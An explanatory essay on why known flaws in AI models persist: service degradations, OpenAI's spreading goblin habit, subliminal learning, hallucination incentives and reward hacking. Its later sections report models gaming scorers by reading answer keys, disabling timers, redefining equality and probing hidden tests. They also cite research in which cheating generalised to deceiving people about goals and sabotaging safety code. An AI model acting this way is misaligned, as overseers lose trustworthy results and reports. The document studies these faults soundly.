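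When a fault affects few requests, it helps more to test those requests directly. If engineers suspect a group of servers, they can send tasks straight to them. If the success rate there has fallen from 70% to 50%, fewer than 100 tasks on those servers and as many on healthy ones will normally reveal the drop. Engineers can also search for a symptom that healthy answers almost never contain. Anthropic now checks for unexpected characters when it deploys new software, which should catch Thai text in an English answer without measuring average quality. The right test for the March 2026 bug was to leave a session idle for more than an hour and then continue it.

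Someone has to suspect the right condition before anyone can write such a test, and that suspicion can come from users. Anthropic says that people who used its feedback command or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find and fix the 2026 problems.

Another approach is to vary the parts of the system one by one. Anthropic used a form of this, called ablation, to find the harm done by its length limits. It removed lines from the system prompt and measured the effect of each. Several weeks of earlier testing had found no loss, but one evaluation in a broader set showed a 3% drop. Making many comparisons also produces false alarms, on average one in every 20 at the 5% significance level when nothing is wrong. Anthropic did not publish the size of the test, but the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

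### Complaints without a confirmed fault

Developers also have reason to be slow to confirm reports, because some complaints that a model has got worse are wrong or overstated. The best-known dispute over such complaints concerned GPT-4. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on tasks that included mathematics, coding and medical exam questions. It found both large improvements and large declines, including an apparent steep drop in GPT-4's ability to tell whether a number is prime.

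The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the study had found a change in behavior but no evidence of lost ability. TechTalks' *The truth about ChatGPT's degrading capabilities* (2023) explains their objection to the mathematics test, in which all 500 numbers were prime. The March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "not prime", so the June version scored very poorly. On 500 composite numbers, the decline disappeared. Both versions were essentially guessing, and both would have scored about 50% on an equal mixture of primes and composites.

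Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish a model's capability, meaning what it can do when prompted in the right way, from its behavior, meaning how it responds to a particular prompt. Fine-tuning, the further training that a developer gives a finished model, can change behavior a great deal while leaving capability mostly intact. In a later summary, they wrote that users needed slightly different prompts to get the same ability out of the model (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2023). This is a fair answer to the claim that GPT-4 had become stupider, but it would not have helped anyone whose software relied on prompts that worked with the March version and failed with the June one.

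The 2026 episode also produced a false alarm. On April 12 the operators of BridgeBench, a test of hallucination, said Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% and called this proof that Anthropic had weakened the model. Paul Calcraft, an outside researcher, pointed out that the first result came from six tasks and the second from 30. VentureBeat reports that the score on the six tasks common to both had fallen only from 87.6% to 85.4%. If each task counts as either right or wrong, chance typically shifts a six-task score of 83% by about 15 points, as much as the reported fall. According to the dates Anthropic later gave, none of its three faulty changes was in force on April 12.

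But the users who complained that month were partly right, and the company's replies understated the problem. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026), published on April 16, reported that Anthropic acknowledged the change of effort and denied that it was related to a shortage of computing power. Anthropic had fixed the reasoning bug six days earlier, but the article doesn't mention it, and the full explanation came a week after the article. Many users believed that Anthropic was secretly degrading its model to save money. As far as anyone outside can tell, the company could truthfully deny this even while other faults were making the product worse.

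OpenAI had a less clear-cut case in the autumn of 2025, when users reported that its coding tool, Codex, had got worse. Tibo (2025) reported for the Codex team in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* that a week of full-time investigation had found no single large fault. The team looked for links between how often users came back and the hardware, software version and time of day of their requests. It removed some older hardware that performed slightly worse, and found a bug that made the model switch languages mid-answer in less than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI also moved all its employees to the setup customers used, and improved its feedback command so that engineers could trace a reported conversation to the machine that had produced it.

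Changes in how people used Codex probably caused part of the decline. When a conversation grew too long, Codex replaced it with a summary, and the team's tests confirmed that quality fell with each summary. Over time, more sessions grew long enough to be summarized, and users also attached more external tools. Someone whose projects grew as they used Codex could therefore get worse results without any change in the model. Axios mentions another possibility, that people get used to an impressive tool and begin to notice its flaws. Neither explanation rules out a fault in the model, so a developer that accepts them too readily will dismiss reports of real faults.

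### Testing a served model from outside

Users can't inspect the model behind an API, but they can test whether its output has changed. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) framed this as a standard statistical problem. The tester collects several answers to each prompt in a set from the API, and the same number from a reference, such as a copy of the model whose weights are public. If the weights are secret, answers saved earlier from the same API can serve as the reference.

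The test then compares answers to the same prompt token by token and counts the positions at which they agree. If the API serves the reference model, an API answer should agree with a reference answer about as often as two reference answers agree with each other. The distance between the two groups is

average agreement within the reference group + average agreement within the API group − 2 × average agreement between the groups

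and it should be close to zero when nothing has changed. To judge whether an observed distance is too large for chance, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recalculate. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the models differ.

In simulations with 25 prompts and ten answers to each, this test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as watermarking and quantization (storing a model's weights less precisely to make it cheaper to run). It used 250 answers from each side, whereas detecting the three-point drop takes thousands of tasks. The test can work with fewer answers because it uses the whole text of each one and checks only whether the output is different, not whether it is worse. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied the test to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models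 (an endpoint is one model as offered by one provider) and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each check cost less than a dollar.

Even at a dollar per check, monitoring 189 endpoints every hour would cost about $4,500 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheaper method for APIs that also return the probabilities behind the model's choice of a token. These can shift even when the visible text stays the same, so the test needs only one token per request. The method's developers checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in models with public weights, which a customer might expect to be the most stable. Many APIs don't return probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that uses only visible output. It looks for prompts on which the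 model is close to a tie between possible next tokens, because a very small change in the model can then alter the answer noticeably. This detects subtle changes at about a thirtieth of the cost of comparable methods.

These tests would probably have missed most of Anthropic's faults. In early August 2025, a sample of 250 answers would have contained about two from the wrong servers. The three changes of 2026 were in Claude Code and related products, so a test of the API would not have detected them. The reasoning bug also appeared only after an hour's pause. Outside methods work best when a provider changes the model for all users.

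A detected change also needs an explanation, which usually only the provider can give. The researchers who ran the hourly tracking asked Lambda and Nebius AI about suspected changes. Both providers declined to share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. Abraham and Bucknall warn that after an unexplained change, a company's compliance documents may describe a different system from the one its customers are using.

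## How did one verbal habit pass from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.5?

Even a provider with full access to its own model may need months to explain a change in the model's behavior. In November 2025, OpenAI found that ChatGPT was mentioning goblins and gremlins more often. The habit grew over the following models, and GPT-5.5 still had it at its release in April 2026. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026), published on April 29, traces the habit to a reward signal meant to make one optional personality sound nerdy.

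The creatures mostly appeared as figures of speech. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman’s ChatGPT Couldn’t Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) collected examples from users, including "because ovens are filthy little goblins".

### Noticing, worrying and explaining

Soon after GPT-5.1 launched, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI searched its answers for verbal tics. The search included "goblin" only because a safety researcher had come across the word a few times and asked colleagues to add it. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. If a word goes from 4 answers in 100,000 to 11, it has risen by 175%, but most users will still never see it. OpenAI did not find the figures especially alarming.

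In March 2026, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger rise in the habit with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI looked for the cause. It found the cause later, on a date it has not published. The discovery lag was about four months if counted from the November launch to March, when OpenAI decided the habit mattered, but OpenAI had already noticed the habit and had its first figures in November.

OpenAI's decision in November was reasonable given the information it had. Some words will become more common with every new model, and investigating all of them would leave a company little time for other work. But OpenAI was judging the habit by how common it was, and a single count can't show whether something in training is still making a habit stronger, which mattered more for the next models.

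### How OpenAI traced the habit

The first clue was that mentions of goblins were concentrated in "Nerdy", a personality ChatGPT users could choose. Its system prompt told the model to be a playful mentor and to make fun of pretension. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so goblins were about 78 times as frequent per response under Nerdy as elsewhere (66.7/2.5 divided by 33.3/97.5). If the model had picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread more evenly.

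A playful system prompt could explain some whimsy but not why the habit grew from one model to the next, so OpenAI examined answers that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. It used Codex to compare answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with other answers to the same task. The reward signal for the Nerdy personality scored the answers with those words higher in 76.2% of the audited datasets. The comparisons did not control for style, and answers that mention goblins are probably more playful in other ways too, so the signal may have rewarded playfulness in general. Either way, training would have made goblins more common in the model's answers.

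This did not explain the one-third of mentions that came from outside Nerdy, where the signal did not apply. OpenAI tracked the words through training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, although they were much rarer without it. The model had apparently learned a general habit from rewards it received only with the Nerdy prompt.

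OpenAI also described a way for the habit to feed itself. Developers often reuse answers that a model wrote during training as examples for further training. If some of the rewarded answers contain goblins, the model then learns to imitate them. A search of the examples used for GPT-5.5 turned up many goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons in the same role. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

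The evidence for this last step is the weakest. OpenAI showed that the examples were in the training data, but did not report training a model without them to see whether it still mentioned goblins. It also conceded that the habit may have begun before GPT-5.1. If so, the Nerdy reward strengthened an existing tendency, and nobody has explained where that tendency came from.

An outside experiment supports the idea that a habit can leak from one personality to others. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained copies of two small open models on answers that included the word "goblin", with a different system prompt for each copy. The Llama copy trained with the prompt "You are a helpful assistant" then mentioned goblins in 60.1% of its answers under that prompt and in 50.5% under others. When the training prompt created a persona far from the model's usual one,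 the habit mostly stayed with that persona. For one such persona, Playful Mentor, which sounds much like Nerdy, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under its own prompt than under others.

That result seems to count against OpenAI's explanation, but the researchers also tried training in two rounds, first with no system prompt and then under a persona. The average gap fell from 63.5 points to 4.8, and the second round raised the goblin rate about equally under all prompts. A persona's habit may therefore spread easily once the ordinary model has a trace of it, which would fit with goblins appearing before GPT-5.1. The training method may also matter. Zhao and colleagues taught the goblin habit by imitation, while OpenAI's model learned it from rewards. The researchers' one experiment with rewards involved a different habit, cheating on programming tasks, which spread to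 every prompt they tried.

They also reduced the leak by penalizing the model during training whenever its behavior without a system prompt drifted from the original. The Llama model's rate of goblin mentions under other prompts fell from 50.5% to 6.1%. The penalty can be applied without knowing in advance which word will spread.

### Why GPT-5.5 had it too

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March. It also removed the reward signal and filtered creature words out of its training data, but it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 had. Employees noticed as soon as they tested it in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for a unicorn drawn in text characters and got something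 closer to a goblin.

After training the model, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex never to "talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were clearly relevant. Wired reported the instruction on April 28, within days of the release, and many people first learned of the flaw from the instruction. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* quotes Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI. He reasoned that companies usually keep system prompts as short as possible, so the model would presumably mention goblins a lot without this instruction. OpenAI published its explanation the next day.

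*'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the company adopted a framework for disclosing misbehavior soon after observing it, even without an explanation or a fix. A verbal tic might not have qualified, but if it had, outsiders could have started looking for mentions of goblins in November.

Like OpenAI's first fix for the flattering GPT-4o, the instruction only restrains the habit. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, for anyone who wants the creatures back. Integrators who write their own system prompts presumably don't have it either, unless they add it.

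A new model can inherit a flaw when its training begins before the developer has found the cause. Suppose a developer starts a training run every two months and needs five months to trace a flaw. The runs that start in months two and four will both use the faulty reward or data. If runs started every six months instead, the developer would find the cause before the next one began. GPT-5.5 came out less than two months after GPT-5.4, and to keep the flaw out of it, OpenAI would have had to find the cause before training started, which was earlier than the release.

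A developer that finds the cause partway through a run can still change the later stages or repeat the earlier ones, though either takes extra work. If it knows only the symptom, it has fewer options. OpenAI could have filtered "goblin" out of its training data in November, but the filter would have missed "raccoon" and "pigeon" and left the reward signal in place.

### Does copying make a habit stronger?

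In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether traits grow when models are repeatedly trained on earlier models' outputs. They gave a model one of seven traits, including sycophancy and a superstitious optimism, trained a fresh copy of the original model on its outputs, and repeated the cycle. The traits mostly faded or held steady. In the experiments where the models wrote free-form documents, a trait grew stronger in only 12 of 270 trials, and the growth usually came with less coherent writing.

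The exception was preference training, in which a model learns to favor one answer over another. Traits grew reliably when each round continued from the previous round's model and favored that model's answers over the original's, but the growth mostly disappeared when each round started again from the original model. The experiments used small datasets and two families of open models, so the results may not carry over to a company's full training process.

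If they do, copying alone is unlikely to have made mentions of goblins more frequent from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4. It could have preserved the habit while the Nerdy reward made it more common. Roe and colleagues see more danger when a provider keeps updating the same model on feedback from users who like a trait, and they name sycophancy as a natural candidate.

### Traits in data that never mention them

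Filtering out creature words works only if the words are what carries the habit. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that appears to have nothing to do with it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the procedure and repeated part of it:

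1. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to love a certain animal, such as owls.
2. The teacher continues lists of random numbers. A filter discards any answer that contains something other than numbers.
3. A "student", which starts as a copy of the same original model, trains on the remaining lists.
4. The researchers ask the student for its favorite animal and compare its answers with those of a second student, whose numbers came from a teacher with no such instruction.

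The effect can be large, but it varies between models. When the teacher's instruction concerned Donald Trump instead of an animal, one Qwen student named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the comparison student. A Gemma model showed a smaller effect and Ministral 8B almost none, and some of the Qwen students became less likely to name the animal their teacher had been told to love.

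*Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes how a preference for owls passed down ten generations of models, each trained on numbers generated by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. Its immediate successors did so in 55.6% of answers, and the tenth generation in 21.1%. When the researchers removed the system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, although measurements of the model's internal activity still showed a shift in the direction of the models that preferred owls. An evaluation run only without the system prompt would have missed the trait. The study covered one harmless preference in three chains of models, two of which the researchers had selected because their teacher models produced plenty of usable data.

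There are good reasons to doubt that this happens often in commercial training. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found the effect in open models only with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged. Training all the weights, as a developer would normally do for a major new model, made the effect vanish. Changing the system prompt also usually weakened or removed it. In one case, a student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of answers under the prompt it had trained with and 12.9% under an empty one, compared with 8.9% for the untrained model. Cloud and colleagues also saw the effect in OpenAI's models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so Nief and colleagues could not check whether the same limits apply there.

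Numbers are also unusual training data. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026) instead tested paraphrases of ordinary text, and two of five traits passed strongly to the student. It used only one small model, GPT-4.1 nano, and left open whether safety-relevant traits would pass the same way. According to *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026), the effect is most consistent when teacher and student derive from the same model. Successive models from one developer are more likely to meet that condition than models from rival companies, but OpenAI has not said how closely GPT-5.5 is related to GPT-5.4.

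The goblin words were visible in the training examples, so subliminal learning isn't needed to explain how the habit spread. But if subliminal learning does occur in large training runs, deleting every goblin from the data might not remove the habit, and the developer would have to test the next model to find out.

### What goblins can show about harmful habits

The word "goblin" is almost ideal for tracing how a habit spreads. It is rare in normal answers, so even a small increase is visible, and a computer can count it in millions of conversations without judging what any of them means. These counts let OpenAI show that a reward given in one setting changed behavior in others. There is no obvious reason why only harmless habits should spread this way, and the cheating in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues also spread.

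The case is a poor guide to how far or how fast a harmful disposition would spread. Other parts of training probably did little to discourage mentions of goblins, whereas developers train directly against many kinds of harm. The months that OpenAI took also don't show how long it would need for something dangerous, because it gave the goblins low priority at first. It would presumably have acted sooner if the word had been a racial slur.

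Most harmful behavior is also much harder to count. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that phrase counts measure surface language, while detecting sycophancy means comparing what the model endorsed with what the situation warranted. The paper proposes measuring a verbal habit by the share of answers that contain it and by the share in which a reader also finds it out of place. A computer can calculate the first from a word list, but the second requires judging each answer. A repair that bans a list of words can likewise change a model's vocabulary without changing its judgments.

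## Why do hallucination and reward hacking persist after they are known?

OpenAI could count mentions of goblins with a word search, but no similar search finds false statements, because an invented date looks just like a real one. Still, developers already know that language models invent facts, so hallucination as a general problem has no discovery lag.

Users who know that a model hallucinates still have to discover which of its answers are false. Suppose 2% of a model's answers to a firm's questions contain an error. An employee who checks answers at random will have to check 50 on average to find one error. If a better model lowers the rate to 0.2%, finding one will take 500 checks on average, and the employee will probably give up long before that. A general warning that the model can make mistakes doesn't help much, because it applies equally to true and false answers.

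Reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the task's designer did not intend, is similarly hard to identify in individual cases. A developer may know that its model sometimes cheats on programming tests and still have to find out whether it cheated on a particular test.

### Why learning from text produces errors

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives the best-known explanation of hallucination. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

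Their explanation starts with pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns roughly how likely each piece of text is to occur in a very large collection. The model rarely misspells a word because spelling follows patterns it can learn. But if it has never seen a person's birthday, it can't work it out from other people's, because birthdays follow no pattern.

Suppose the training text contains 1,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 200 of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. An estimator that goes back to Alan Turing uses this 20% share as the probability that the next such statement would be about a person not seen so far. If a model has learned the proportions of the text, roughly 20% of the birthdays it gives will therefore be for people it knows nothing about. Nearly all of these will be wrong, since only one of the 365 possible dates is right.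 Einstein's birthday is not affected, because so many texts mention it.

Kalai and colleagues generalize this by comparing two tasks, writing statements and judging whether statements are valid. Let V be the set of valid statements and E the set of plausible errors, and write |V| and |E| for their sizes. The judging test is half valid statements from the training text and half errors picked at random. The model serves as the judge, and it accepts a statement if it gives that statement a probability above 1/|E|. Then

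error rate in writing ≥ 2 × error rate in judging − |V|/|E| − δ

The factor of 2 appears because errors make up only half of the judging test. If the judge accepts a fraction *a* of the errors, each accepted error has a probability above 1/|E|, so the model must produce one of them at least a fraction *a* of the time. But accepting these errors adds only *a*/2 to the judge's error rate.

The last two terms allow for valid statements that the judge rejects. The fraction |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays. The term δ is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted statements and their share of the training text. Pretraining pushes δ toward zero, because whenever there is a difference, the model could predict the text better by scaling those probabilities up or down. Consistent with this, OpenAI found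 that the pretrained GPT-4 model's confidence on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well.

So a model that has learned the proportions of its training text can't write much more reliably than it can tell true statements from false ones. The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors, but real text contains many, and models repeat some of them.

Better models remove the causes of some errors. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials. Models read text as tokens, which makes letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, which was trained to reason in writing before it answers, spelled the word out and correctly answered 1.

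Hallucination is still avoidable in a finished product. Kalai and colleagues point out that a program would never hallucinate if it answered from a database of questions and answers, used a calculator for arithmetic, and replied "I don't know" to everything else. Their proof applies to the model at the end of pretraining, and a developer can then train it to admit ignorance.

### Why tests reward guessing

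Developers train their models further, but then judge them mostly by tests that give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. If a model has a probability p of being right, a guess earns p points on average and "I don't know" earns none, so even a wild guess is worth making.

Suppose two models can each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. The first answers "I don't know" to the other 30 and scores 70. The second guesses and gets 6 of the 30 right, so it scores 76 and ranks higher, although it has made 24 false statements and the first none. If the test subtracted a point for each wrong answer, the second would score 52 and the first would still score 70.

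Kalai and colleagues looked at ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but under its grading instructions an admission of ignorance may still have scored lower than a fair answer that contained hallucinations.

They propose that each question should name a confidence threshold t, and that a wrong answer should cost t/(1 − t) points. The expected score of a guess is then

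p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. A model does best by answering only when its confidence exceeds the stated threshold. The table gives the expected score of an answer; "I don't know" always scores zero.

| Probability of being right | No penalty | Penalty of 1 (t = 50%) | Penalty of 3 (t = 75%) | Penalty of 9 (t = 90%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −0.80 | −2.60 | −8.00 |
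| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

(For t = 75%, the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its formula gives 3.) Some exams for people have used such penalties, including earlier versions of the American SAT.

They argue that adding one more hallucination test would not be enough, because a model that did well on it would lose points on all the others. They contrast this with the habit of opening answers with "Certainly". A developer can test for that word and train the habit away because doing so affects hardly any other test, and the same is probably true of the habit of mentioning goblins.

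### How far the explanation goes

The first half of the argument depends on what counts as an error. Kalai and Santosh Vempala's 2024 version of the theory counts a statement as a fact if the source of the training text could have produced it. *Innovation* (2026) points out that this definition ignores whether the statement is true. A model trained on Wikipedia would be hallucinating whenever it wrote something true that wasn't in Wikipedia. This objection mostly doesn't apply to the 2025 paper, which sorts statements into valid and erroneous. That approach requires assuming that the training text has no errors, but the assumption makes the paper's estimate of errors too low rather than too high.

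The half of the argument about tests has weaker support. It rests on a survey of benchmarks and a sound point about incentives, but Kalai and colleagues did not train a model under the new scoring to see whether it hallucinated less. Developers also don't have to wait for the benchmarks to change, since they can reward "I don't know" in their own training. Public rankings may explain why they don't do more of it. Another reason is probably that customers who often get "I don't know" may switch to a competitor whose model guesses, especially if they can't tell that it is guessing.

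Kalai and colleagues' theory sorts answers into three outcomes (right, wrong and "I don't know"), and they concede that this leaves out differences between small and serious errors. A biography with one wrong date among fifty true statements counts as an error, just like one that is entirely invented. Letting the model search the web reduces hallucination, but the tests still reward guessing when the search finds nothing.

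### Error rates in 2026

By OpenAI's measurements, its models made considerably fewer factual errors during 2026. The Decoder reported company figures for two ChatGPT models released in August, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Sol. On questions about finance, medicine and law, the share of answers with at least one factual error was about 62% lower for Luna and 68% lower for Sol than for GPT-5.5 Instant. Nobody outside the company had verified these figures. In September OpenAI said that GPT-6 Sol made about half as many mistakes as its predecessor, according to Help Net Security's *GPT-6 Sol and Luna arrive with 50% lower API prices* (2026).

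Those figures are relative, so a reader can't tell from them how often to expect a false answer. If 10% of the old model's answers contained an error, a 68% fall leaves 3.2%, but if only 1% did, it leaves 0.32%.

The September test is also biased toward mistakes that people notice, because OpenAI built it from real conversations in which users had flagged an error. If a user believed a false claim about a drug interaction, that conversation would not have been included. A model could therefore improve a great deal on this test and much less on errors that nobody catches.

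Improvements also don't reach all users at once. OpenAI said in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) that people using GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna in Codex or ChatGPT Work would stay on the July versions while ChatGPT got the August ones, so two versions with the same name were in use at the same time.

Even a low hallucination rate produces many false answers when a model is widely used. OpenAI claims more than 1.2 billion weekly users for ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rolls Out GPT-6 To All ChatGPT Users*. If each of them asked one factual question a week and 0.5% of the answers were false, users would receive six million false answers a week and would have to find them one at a time.

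### The GPT-6 Luna update

On October 29, 2026, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-6 Luna less flattering and shortened its answers. OpenAI released it even though, according to the accompanying document, the new version made more factual errors than the October 7 version on all six of OpenAI's measures. The error rates were still lower than those of GPT-5.6 Luna, the August model.

The six error rates appear only in a chart, without figures in the text, as Infobae reported. OpenAI did give figures for its tests of health questions:

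| Measure | October 7 version | October 29 version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average length of answer, in characters | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The mental health score fell by 3.05 points, which is unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version's score. If the old version's score is equally uncertain, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points.

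HealthBench scores can also be wrong. On September 22, OpenAI (2026) corrected the HealthBench figures in the system card (the technical report that accompanies a model) for GPT-6 Astra because it had misconfigured the earlier evaluations. But a similar mistake could explain the Luna results only if it affected several tests in the same direction.

OpenAI can defend the release on the grounds that flattery is also a flaw, one the company had good reason to take seriously after the GPT-4o affair. If reducing flattery prevents more harm than the additional errors cause, the update was an improvement. Outsiders can't judge this from the published evidence, because OpenAI gave no figures for the error rates and, as the specialist site Mixed pointed out, no comparative results for flattery. Users are also badly placed to judge, since they will notice shorter, cooler answers but few will notice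 a slight increase in factual errors.

The update reached people on the free plan and the cheap Go plan, and people who use ChatGPT without signing in. Plus and Pro subscribers get Luna only after they use up their allowance of the better model. People who pay OpenAI little or nothing are therefore the most exposed to the additional errors.

### Cheating on tests in 2025

Hallucinations can arise without any reward for them. Reward hacking comes more directly from the scoring, because if a model finds a way to get a high score without doing the work, reinforcement learning strengthens that behavior too.

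METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, documented reward hacking in detail in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). The report focuses on OpenAI's o3, which METR tested on automatically scored programming and AI research tasks. In one task, o3 had to write a fast program for a graphics chip, and the scoring software compared the program's result with a correct answer calculated beforehand. The program o3 wrote searched the computer's memory for that answer and returned it instead of calculating its own. It also disabled the mechanism the scorer used to measure running time, so it appeared to be almost infinitely fast. In another task, o3 redefined "equals" so that every comparison of its answer with the correct one came out true.

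How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. In HCAST, a broad set of software tasks, METR found cheating in 0.7% of an early o3 version's runs. In RE-Bench, a set of harder tasks in AI research engineering, the rate was about 30%, and on one task o3 cheated at some point in every run. METR suggested that the rates differed because o3 could read the entire scoring program on RE-Bench, which made cheating easier and may also have prompted it to try. The difficulty of the tasks and differences in the surrounding software may have contributed.

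These rates are probably too low, because each of METR's detection methods can miss cases. METR looked for suspiciously high scores on RE-Bench, and for HCAST it used another model to flag possible cheating in the transcripts. People then reviewed the suspicious runs. When METR tried both methods on the same runs by an older Claude model, both found the same two cases, the transcript check alone found two more, and the score check alone found one.

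The overlap between the two methods can be used to estimate how many cases both missed, the way ecologists estimate how many animals they haven't caught. One method found 3 cases and the other 4, with 2 in common, so the estimated total is 3 × 4 / 2 = 6, one more than the 5 METR knew about. The estimate is very rough with so few cases, and it assumes that the methods miss cases independently. If some kinds of cheating are hard for both methods to detect, the true number is higher.

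Misunderstanding of the task explains little of why reward hacking persists. Earlier reward hackers, such as a program that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners, had no representation of what their designers wanted. But when METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-chip task fitted the user's intention, it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, though, it reliably claimed that its cheating was what the user wanted.

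Asking o3 not to cheat hardly helped. METR ran one RE-Bench task 20 times with each of several instructions and counted how often o3's first reply contained a plan to cheat. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reproduces some of the results. With the original instructions, o3 planned to cheat in 16 of 20 runs. When METR asked it to use only methods that the designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 19. Chance could easily produce that difference, so the request may not have increased cheating, but there is no sign that it reduced it. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs.

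METR considered the cheating fairly harmless at the time. The programs usually failed in obvious ways, and o3 openly described what it was doing.

### A measurement that cheating made useless

A year later the same flaw stopped METR from measuring a new model properly. METR usually reports a model's time horizon, which is how long a human needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June, METR (2026) gave three estimates, depending on how it treated the runs in which it had detected cheating.

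| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave those runs out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

The longest of METR's tasks take people about a day, while 270 hours is nearly seven full-time working weeks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

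How testers count cheating can greatly change a model's measured time horizon. Suppose a model tries a ten-hour task ten times, succeeding honestly three times, cheating successfully four times and failing three times. If cheating counts as failure, its success rate is 30% and its time horizon is under ten hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is over ten hours. If the tester drops the four cheating runs, the rate is 50% and the horizon is exactly ten hours.

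Counting a run in which the model cheated as a failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve the task honestly, while counting the run as a success gives credit for work the model didn't do. Dropping these runs left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks. METR considered none of the three resulting figures a robust measurement.

METR detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. In some tasks the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to find out what the secret tests contained, and in another it extracted hidden code that described the expected answer. So the flaw had not faded in the year since METR's first account, although METR warns that a task's wording also affects how often a model cheats.

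METR was somewhat reassured by how visible this behavior was, because if OpenAI can detect and report cheating, it would probably also detect something worse, such as a systematic attempt to gain power. But METR would worry more if future models showed much less misbehavior, because they might have learned to hide it. That makes improvements hard to interpret. For example, Help Net Security reported that GPT-6 Sol and Luna did better than their predecessors in OpenAI's own tests of whether models make misleading claims about their coding work.

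METR's evaluation was not fully independent, because METR had signed a confidentiality agreement and OpenAI had to approve the text. METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

### Can learning to cheat change other behavior?

In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported that learning to cheat on programming tasks can lead a model to misbehave in other ways. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. At about the same point that the model learned to cheat, it began to do other things they had not trained it to do, including deceiving people about its goals and trying to sabotage code for AI safety research.

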